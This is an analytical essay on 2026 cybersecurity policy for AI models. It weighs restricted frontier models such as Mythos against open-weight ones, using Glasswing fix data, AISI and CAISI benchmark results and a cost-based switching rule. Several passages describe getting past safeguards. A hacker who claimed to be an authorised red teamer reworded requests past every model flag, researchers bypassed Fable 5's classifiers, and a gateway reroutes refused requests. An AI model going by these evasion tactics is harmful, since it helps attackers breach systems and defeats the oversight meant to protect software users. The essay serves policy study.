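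Saxe's case depends on whether defenders or attackers adopt AI faster. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. He argues that defenders also have more to gain from AI, because skilled attackers hardly need it. In his experience, testers hired to break into companies reach their objectives alarmingly often. He expected breaches to surge once AI could find unknown flaws, if a shortage of those flaws had been holding attackers back, but by July 2026 he had seen no surge.

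Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that before June, an attacker who used a frontier model had to leave a log of methods and targets on the developer's servers. Attackers can now avoid that risk by running GLM-5.2 privately. Saxe argues that under the restrictions, attackers can work unobserved with a nearly equal model while defenders are denied the better, monitored one.

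Saxe therefore wants developers to offer frontier security abilities widely through closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He would admit people first and cut off those who misuse the model, rather than vet them beforehand as Anthropic and OpenAI do. He accepts that some attackers would get in, but expects most to stay away from a service where dedicated teams watch for them. He also wants American labs to release stronger open-weight models, and defenders to use AI on ordinary weaknesses such as exposed administrator pages, missing multi-factor login and outdated software. He says he would support locking a model down if evidence ever favoured it.

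Saxe's evidence about hired testers covers people who are already skilled. Restrictions may matter more for the unskilled, and Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. Monitoring, unlike a refusal, can also come too late, because closing an account cannot retrieve an exploit that the user has already copied. Attackers have not always avoided closed models either, and Saxe himself cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using Claude for partly automated break-ins.

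Those reports also support him, since Anthropic could study the break-ins only because it had records of them. A novice whom Claude refuses can try an open-weight model, and no developer will write a report about that use. This argument works for abilities that open-weight models already have. But if only the newest closed model has an ability, a refused novice can't get it elsewhere until other models catch up, and wide access would remove that delay.

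### When a user would switch

Cisco Talos' "safety penalty" is the loss a defender suffers when safeguards block legitimate work. A user can weigh it against the closed model's greater ability with a simple rule. Let *c* be the closed model's success rate on the requests it answers, *r* the share it refuses, and *o* the open-weight model's success rate. The user leaves when

*c* × (1 − *r*) < *o*

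Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed model refuses 35 per cent of requests and succeeds on 80 per cent of those it accepts. It completes 0.80 × 0.65, or 52 per cent, of all requests, fewer than an open-weight model that completes 60 per cent. If refusals fall to 14 per cent, the closed model completes about 69 per cent, more than the open-weight model. Anthropic reported a cut in refusals of about the same proportion with Fable 5.2.

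The two models tie when refusals reach 1 − *o*/*c*, which is 25 per cent here. If the open-weight model improves to 70 per cent, they tie at 12.5 per cent, and a refusal rate of 14 per cent puts the restricted model behind. A developer can therefore lose users without changing its filters.

Now suppose that the lower refusal rate is available only after verification, and that applying takes as much effort as completing two tasks. Someone with 100 tasks loses two percentage points and still gets about 67 per cent from the closed model. Someone with five tasks loses 40 points and gets only 29 per cent, so the open-weight model is the better choice. Verification is worth the effort from about 23 tasks, or about 46 if applicants expect only an even chance of approval. A consultant might have 46 tasks in a month, but a hobbyist trying a first bounty probably doesn't.

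The rule's largest omission is that people can use both models. In the first example, someone who sends only the refused 35 per cent of requests to the open-weight model completes 52 + 21, or 73 per cent, which is more than either model completes alone. Cisco Talos describes a gateway that does this automatically, detecting refusals and rerouting those requests to a model the organisation controls. The drawback is the extra work of maintaining two systems and making them interpret requests in the same way. The refused requests may be harder than average, but the combination still reaches 66 per cent if the open-weight model completes only 40 per cent of them. The rule is therefore better at predicting where blocked work goes than at predicting whether users cancel their subscriptions.

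Some blocked requests may still succeed. If Opus 4.8 completed 30 per cent of the requests that Fable hands over, the total in the first example would rise from 52 to 62.5 per cent, just enough to keep the user. Refusals are a bigger problem in long tasks. If an agent needs ten answers to finish a job and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusal, about 40 per cent of jobs will hit at least one. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, whereas an automated agent may fail. During a live attack, even a successful second attempt may come too late.

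Open-weight models also refuse some requests. The one that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 6.6 per cent of the students' requests, and its success rate has to count those refusals as failures. The rule also omits the difficulty of running an open-weight model. Cisco Talos warns that buying suitable chips can take months and that few security teams employ people who can operate them.

Some users would choose an open-weight model even if the closed one never refused. Uren cites low price, the ability to run the model on one's own hardware, and proven skill at security work as reasons to choose one. Restrictions did not cause the switch if a user left for the lower price or to run the model on their own hardware.

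Finally, the rule assumes that people know the rates. Cisco Talos advises security teams to audit how often their models refuse requests, which a company with thousands of logged prompts can do. A beginner has only a few attempts to judge by and may give up on a model after the first refusal.

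## The view that restrictions protect defenders

Supporters of the restrictions mainly want to protect everyone who runs software with unfixed flaws, even though a refusal hinders the person who receives it. Anthropic argues in *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, "Defenders need an advantage, and the window to build one is open now." Supporters add that a developer can supervise a model on its own servers, and that vetting keeps honest researchers under that supervision.

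### How the head start works

Suppose a new closed model can find a flaw in a web server that every older tool has missed. The developer first gives the model to the people who maintain the server. They find the flaw and release a patch, and the companies that run the server install it. Some months later an equally capable open-weight model appears, and a criminal uses it to search the same code. If all has gone well, the criminal finds only flaws that most of those companies have already patched.

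AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this interval "preparation time". Anthropic says Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Neither organisation expects to keep the ability from attackers for good. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

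Anthropic's reason for not giving everybody the model at once is that AI has made flaws quick to find but not quick to fix. It warned in May that software often stays exposed for a long time between the discovery of a flaw and most users installing the patch, and that models like Mythos make it cheaper to attack in the meantime. Attackers needed about two days to exploit the React2Shell flaw. Saxe argues that defenders would outpace attackers if everyone had access, because defenders own far more computing power, but computing power does little to make a hospital install an update sooner.

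OpenAI puts less weight on the delay and more on getting its tools to many kinds of defenders. It describes a "security flywheel" in which researchers report flaws, other companies keep the vulnerable code out of new products, monitoring firms look for attacks, and network providers block likely attacks while patches roll out. Blocking can protect a server before its owner has updated it.

A head start helps only with flaws whose patches users install before it ends. Suppose it lasts six months. If review takes a month, patching two weeks and installation three months, most users are protected six weeks before it ends. If the finding first waits four months for a reviewer, most users get the patch two and a half months too late. Anthropic reported that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so patching need not be the slowest step.

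### What the selected defenders found and fixed

The Firefox browser is the best-documented success. Its maker, Mozilla, was not a Glasswing member but got Mythos Preview through an existing relationship with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system its engineers built, which pointed the model at one file at a time, told it that the file contained a bug, and asked for a test case that triggered the bug. Requiring a test case weeded out plausible but imaginary flaws. Engineers then removed duplicates, judged severity and wrote patches.

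Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla's engineers generally don't build a working exploit to check a bug, even one rated high severity, and a real attacker would usually need to combine several bugs.

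Anthropic points out that this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the public model Opus 4.6. Some of the difference must be due to Mozilla's engineering, because it improved its system between the two releases. It built that system with Opus 4.6 and found serious bugs before it tried Mythos. Earlier defensive work also helped, because closing a route of attack works whichever model the attacker has. In the logs, engineers saw the model repeatedly try to escape from the browser's sandbox, the walled-off process that displays web pages, by a route that Mozilla had already closed.

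After about a month, Glasswing's partners, some 50 organisations, had also reported finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic's May update gives no total for the flaws the partners fixed, but it includes indirect signs of fixes, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

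The record is more complete for open-source software because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find there. The table compares the main results.

| Effort | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, in their own software, to 22 May | More than 10,000 high or critical | No total in the May update |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 | 629 |
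| Claude Security customers using Opus 4.7, three weeks in May | No figure | More than 2,100 |

Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the open-source findings to maintainers by 2 November, and maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of them, up from 6 per cent on 22 May. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the May figures as 1,596 reports and 97 patches. But between those dates Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers fixed about three, so the number of reports without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

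Not every report needs a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, and warns that they may include false alarms. Even a confirmed bug may be in code that nobody can reach in practice, so the maintainer may reasonably leave it alone. On the other hand, the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if nobody has installed it.

### How to read the low number of fixes

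Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, thinks the scheme has failed by its own standard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 on the same date. The ledger may lag behind, but outsiders can't check the higher figure flaw by flaw. Garrity also found that between 8 September and 2 November Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings, while the ledger gained 15 fixes and 1,668 duplicates.

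Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. That is good for the software's users, but it means Anthropic's early access added less than its totals suggest. It also suggests that flaws in the queue are not especially hard to find, so an attacker might find them too.

Garrity's other main statistic is harder to interpret. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities and knows of attacks on only two. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attacks would be rare either if the flaws were never very useful to attackers or if the defenders' head start worked.

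The quality of the reports varies as well. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but the confirmation rate was much lower at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had looked at 34 of them, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. curl is only one project, and the firms' rate includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that a maintainer would choose not to fix. Still, a volunteer who has to read several reports to find one minor flaw may reasonably question whether defenders are getting the advantage.

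Anthropic concedes much of this. When it launched its Cyber Mission, a wider programme to help defenders, in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company blames a shortage of people to check the findings. The service, OSS Scanner, gives projects that ask for it free, regular scans by the company's strongest models, but maintainers check the findings themselves. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic undertakes to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of findings, and to include a draft patch where it has one.

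Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos. Anthropic attributes this speed to the businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla also had paid engineers fixing its own code. Early access therefore seems to lead to quick fixes where the organisation that finds a flaw can also repair it, while elsewhere a stronger model mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

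OpenAI has tried to help with repairs from the start. Its Codex Security tool analyzes how someone might attack a program, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. Selected maintainers of important open-source projects can get the tool and free credits on certain conditions. OpenAI's May announcement gives no count of fixes, so it is hard to say whether this approach works better than Anthropic's.

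Critics could argue that the backlog is a reason to give many more researchers access, since they might check findings and write patches. Supporters can reply that newcomers with Mythos would also send thousands of new reports to maintainers who are already short of time. I expect both effects, and which is larger probably depends on whether anyone pays for the repair work.

### Watching a hosted model and withdrawing it

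A developer that hosts a model can look for misuse, ban users, tighten the safeguards after someone bypasses them, and withdraw the model. AISI argues that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. AISI's testers met few obstacles in recent open-weight models. One of these models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

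The Fable 5 affair in June and July shows the value and limits of this control. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 with classifiers, which Amazon's researchers soon bypassed. Anthropic could then replace the classifier for every user at once, which nobody could have done for an open-weight model with the same weakness.

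Criminals have misused closed models too. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report in which its threat team describes operations it identified and disrupted over the previous eight months. This supports the claim that a developer can catch some offenders, but it doesn't show how many the company missed.

The power to withdraw a model also has a drawback for defenders. During the June export controls, security teams that had built their work around Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to find another model. AISI lists the provider's inability to change or retire open-weight models as one of their benefits. A company that defends a hospital might well keep an open-weight model in reserve for this reason, even if it has never had a request refused.

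Monitoring also raises a privacy problem, since the customer's unreported flaws pass through the developer's servers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that checks automatically for misuse without retaining the customer's data. That may reassure large companies, but individual members of the verification programme still have to accept that Anthropic keeps their data.

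To widen access while keeping control, Anthropic is also working with security vendors to run Mythos in the background of their products. The company argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards something harmful. The risk is much lower if a customer can get only a patch or an alert. A hospital's technicians could use such a product to repair a flaw but could not ask it for an exploit. The separation is imperfect, because a description of an unpatched flaw is useful to an attacker. It also does not help penetration testers, who need the exploit.

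### Keeping honest researchers inside

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI argues that blocking is enough. Anthropic says that defenders also "need access to the best tools", and verification is supposed to give them that access. An approved researcher gets a stronger model than any available for download, and so has less reason to switch. The developer knows who is making each request and can remove anyone who breaks the rules.

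OpenAI adds that it can expand access as its checks improve. Before loosening its safeguards further, it wants more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. Someone who is refused this year might therefore qualify later.

Anthropic's record gives this some support. It started with about 50 organisations in April, added roughly 150 in June, and opened a tier to individuals in October. But in June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A scheme that large would be very different from one that began with a list of invited partners, and neither company's programme rules show how close it has come to that size.

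The argument also holds only for people who can join, and the rules exclude the teenager and the independent exploit writer however honest they are. Supporters could fairly reply that the teenager does not need Mythos to learn how a ten-year-old bug works. But that supports limiting only the strongest model, and the safeguards on ordinary models also block exploit work.

### Choosing whom to protect first

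Whoever draws up a list of approved defenders has to predict which organisations matter most, and attackers may target others. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie predict that Anthropic will miss things, and that when the gap is in the software of a hospital or a power grid, it will harm people who had no say in the choice. A company may also not know that it needs special access until somebody attacks it. Hugging Face had a related problem when a commercial model refused to help it investigate a break-in.

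Anthropic replies that it picks organisations whose code many others depend on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such a partner repairs a flaw, it also protects customers Anthropic doesn't know about. This is a good answer for flaws in shared code, but choosing partners this way doesn't help a business whose own server is badly configured, or one that needs a capable model immediately because intruders are already in its systems.

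Schneier and Lie reason that AI models do best on code like the code they were trained on, which is mostly popular and open source. Mythos might therefore find few flaws when a generalist uses it on specialised software, such as the controls of a water plant or the software inside a heart monitor. An attacker who knows such systems well could supply the knowledge the model lacks, so Schneier and Lie want friendly specialists to have access too.

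Anthropic has made some effort to reach them. The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and the partners came from more than 15 countries. In October the company announced that it would send engineers, as well as models, to defenders of the machinery behind power, water and transport. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the company enlisted 11 firms to work on such systems. The dashboard for its open-source scans also includes a flaw in DHIS2, which health ministries use to collect data, and another in open62541, which helps industrial machines communicate.

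Those two programs are open source, so Anthropic could scan them without anyone's permission. To scan the private code in a medical device, it needs the maker to take part. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* supports the scheme partly because open-source maintainers are under more stress than ever, with AI-generated bug reports adding to their work. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers secure their software. Credits pay for the use of a model, but a volunteer who maintains a small project alongside a full-time job may need a paid colleague more.

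### The gatekeeper objection

Some security companies now compete for access to AI models that only the developers can grant. Axios observed in June that a security company's advantage used to come from its talent, data and infrastructure, but now depends partly on which models it can use. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also benefits developers commercially, because they can charge for a powerful model while presenting the limits on it as a safety measure.

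Some of Anthropic's answers to other objections strengthen this objection. If chosen vendors can build Mythos into their products, a hospital gets better protection, but a rival vendor without access may lose the hospital as a customer. A three-person testing firm that waits months for approval may lose customers too. This can happen even if the developers don't mean to favour anyone.

Anthropic had no formal programme for Mythos when Axios raised its concern, before the October reform. It now publishes criteria for its tiers, which is fairer than private lobbying, and a company it turns down can apply to OpenAI. That option is of limited help, however, if both companies ask for similar evidence that a small firm lacks.

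Schneier and Lie accept that Anthropic seems to be acting responsibly, but they object to a private company deciding alone which parts of society's infrastructure come first. They ask for independent audits, compulsory publication of performance figures and internationally coordinated rules. Anthropic's dashboard supplies some of these figures, including a false-alarm rate, but the company publishes it voluntarily and chooses what to count. For its most permissive tier, Anthropic shares the decision on new applicants with the US government. This gives a public authority a say, but for a water company in Portugal or Kenya, that authority is a foreign government.

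## The view that open-weight progress makes restrictions matter little

Access restrictions give defenders a head start until an open-weight model can do the same work as the restricted one. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, and Bruce Schneier think this happens too soon for the restrictions to achieve much.

### Two arguments that control will fail

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed and called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about securing their own systems and those of companies.

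One of Uren's examples is Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January. Independent evaluators compared it with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both less than three months older, and found it competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren therefore claims only that open-weight models speed up expert users, and says they cannot yet run a whole campaign on their own.

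Uren also describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS studied his working files and found that he often gave vague instructions and let Claude fill in the rest. He told the models he was on an authorised red team. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past every flag by rewording. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine, though this is a judgement and not a test result. The case is also weak evidence about the present safeguards, because Anthropic added its security classifiers two versions later, with Opus 4.7.

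Schneier goes further in Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calling all attempts at control futile, including selective access, filters, export controls and a pause in research. Most such measures apply in one country, and most cannot affect a model that someone runs at home. He puts any American lead at "only a few months' worth". Schneier and David Lie had still thought it sensible, in their earlier essay, to let the largest vendors patch first.

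Schneier also complains that restrictions harm defenders, which seems to conflict with the claim that restrictions achieve nothing. If open-weight models could do everything, a defender who was refused access to a restricted model would lose little by using an open one. The two complaints are compatible if attackers can manage with the second-best model while defenders need the best. One reason to think so, which Schneier gives, is that newer models will attack software that older models wrote.

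Neither writer shows that restrictions have no effect on which models researchers choose. Schneier warns that defenders will turn to Chinese models because the American ones are "artificially hobbled". Under the switching rule described earlier, researchers are more likely to switch as the gap between open-weight and frontier models narrows, because even a low refusal rate can then be enough to make them change. Open-weight progress could therefore make the restrictions nearly useless against attackers while increasing their effect on which models researchers use.

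### AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's July 2026 study is the most careful public attempt to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in security work. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that performed about as well. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's.

The first part used 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need:

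| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The expert level has only eight tasks, though, so each one accounts for more than 12 percentage points of a model's score at that level.

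The second part was a cyber range, a practice network built to be attacked. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it came out.

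The range of four to seven months comes from these results. AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed.

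AISI places less weight on the range results because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate every model's ability. But AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

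### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the ability to build exploits

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, was the next test of the gap. AISI examined it with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence.

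The agencies also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit in stages, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent but never ran arbitrary code, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. A researcher could therefore have used Kimi K3 to crash a browser but could not have relied on it to take the browser over.

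GLM-5.3 followed in August with results much closer to the frontier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai measured the model at 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score (%) | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0 | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5 | Z.ai |
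| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | CAISI |

Scores from different testers are only roughly comparable. Z.ai got 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, three points more than CAISI did. Even so, GLM-5.3 scores close to Mythos Preview, the April model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release, and far below Mythos 5, released in June.

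Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in source code, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and the three scores are within a point of each other, so the test may no longer separate the models. There is also some evidence from real software. According to Axios, Z.ai said on a new disclosure site that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel.

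An experiment at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows that GLM-5.3's exploit score can translate into practical attacks. Mozilla often publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page, which could then copy files from the victim's computer. The published fixes showed where the flaws were, which made the task easier than finding unknown flaws, but the exploits were still complete attacks on a well-defended browser.

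Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) stands by most of that argument but is nervous about it after a wave of serious disclosures in October. "By all measures" is too strong. On Epoch AI's index, which combines several security tests, GLM-5.3 scores 160 and Mythos Preview 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some models' scores rest on only a few tests, so the five-point gap may not mean much.

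### What a lag in months conceals

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag at six to seven months. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, but the difference does not mean the gap widened, because Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 launched. Measured from GLM-5.3's August launch, the lag behind models of similar strength was four or five months.

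The lag between open-weight and closed models grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. On the index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In the spring, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag in general ability at four months. Security skills appear to lag more than general ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index at its release, yet it scored below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

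The same lag in months can also mean very different gaps in capability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on AISI's expert tasks of 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, released in April, so a one-month lag in April meant a gap of 19 points. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match jumps of that kind.

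More jumps followed. AISI has built harder ranges since April, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models completed the hardest one in every finished run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly matched Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, never completed it. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the range as the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It is better secured than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in, so the models had to find their own.

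Anthropic's newest model also improved at finding flaws. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed about 190 flaws, compared with about 340 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the result may not carry over to unknown flaws. Two outside reports support the result. An unnamed security firm said that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled" what Mythos 5.1 had achieved when scanning Firefox.

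Schneier is right that the lead lasts only months, but within a few months in 2026, models went from stalling partway through a weakly defended network to taking over a well-defended one.

The restrictions may even lengthen closed models' lead. Some American officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's security results fit that accusation. If they are right, a closed model that refuses to write an exploit also deprives rival developers of a training example. But Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more practice tasks, a method that does not obviously need a closed model's exploits. If practice is enough, withholding answers will not delay open-weight developers for long. Distilled models may also be less limited than they were. Noah Lebovic, who tests models for security work, writes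 in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that a distilled copy was always worse than the original until recently, but that this "no longer consistently holds", citing the hacking ability of GLM 5.1.

### How the harness makes up for a weaker model

A model on its own produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs its commands, feeds back the results and controls what it tries next. Schneier argues that a good harness can make a smaller open-weight model perform as well as a frontier one. His example is the Czech company Aisle, which he says reproduced Mythos's results at finding vulnerabilities with a smaller, cheaper model and better software. That example doesn't cover exploiting vulnerabilities, where open-weight models have trailed most. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, similarly treats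 risk as a product of the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together.

A harness can help by feeding the model one file at a time and discarding findings that fail a test, as Mozilla's did. It can also coordinate several copies of a model. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, in which agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266 but used about four times as many tokens.

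The simplest method is to try again. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At AISI's prices, one task with Opus 4.5 cost as much as 44 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If DeepSeek had only a 5 per cent chance of solving a harder problem, 44 attempts would give it about a 90 per cent chance of solving it at least once. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, a company that automates penetration testing, told CyberScoop that cheaper models can now "leapfrog" a frontier model in this way. Six months earlier, he said, an open-weight model would have got lost on a long task, and extra attempts would not have helped.

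XBOW's mid-range group includes GLM-5.2, but also closed models such as Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.5, so its findings are only partly about open-weight models. The clearest improvement in the report was also in a closed model, GPT-5.5, which missed 10 per cent of vulnerabilities, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-5, and did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. According to XBOW, Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws in source code but less effective at exploiting them, and it performed worse when it could not interact with the live site. The most expensive model may therefore not be the best value for testing a running website.

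Repeated attempts don't help if the model never succeeds, and Kimi K3 never gained full control of V8. They also require an automatic way to recognise success, such as the hidden string in a CTF. In a code review without test cases, fifty attempts may produce fifty lists of doubtful findings. Failures also have to be harmless. If Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones once in ten runs, it would need seven runs for a better than even chance of completing it. On a practice range those runs cost only money, but on a client's network each failure could set off an alarm or crash a server.

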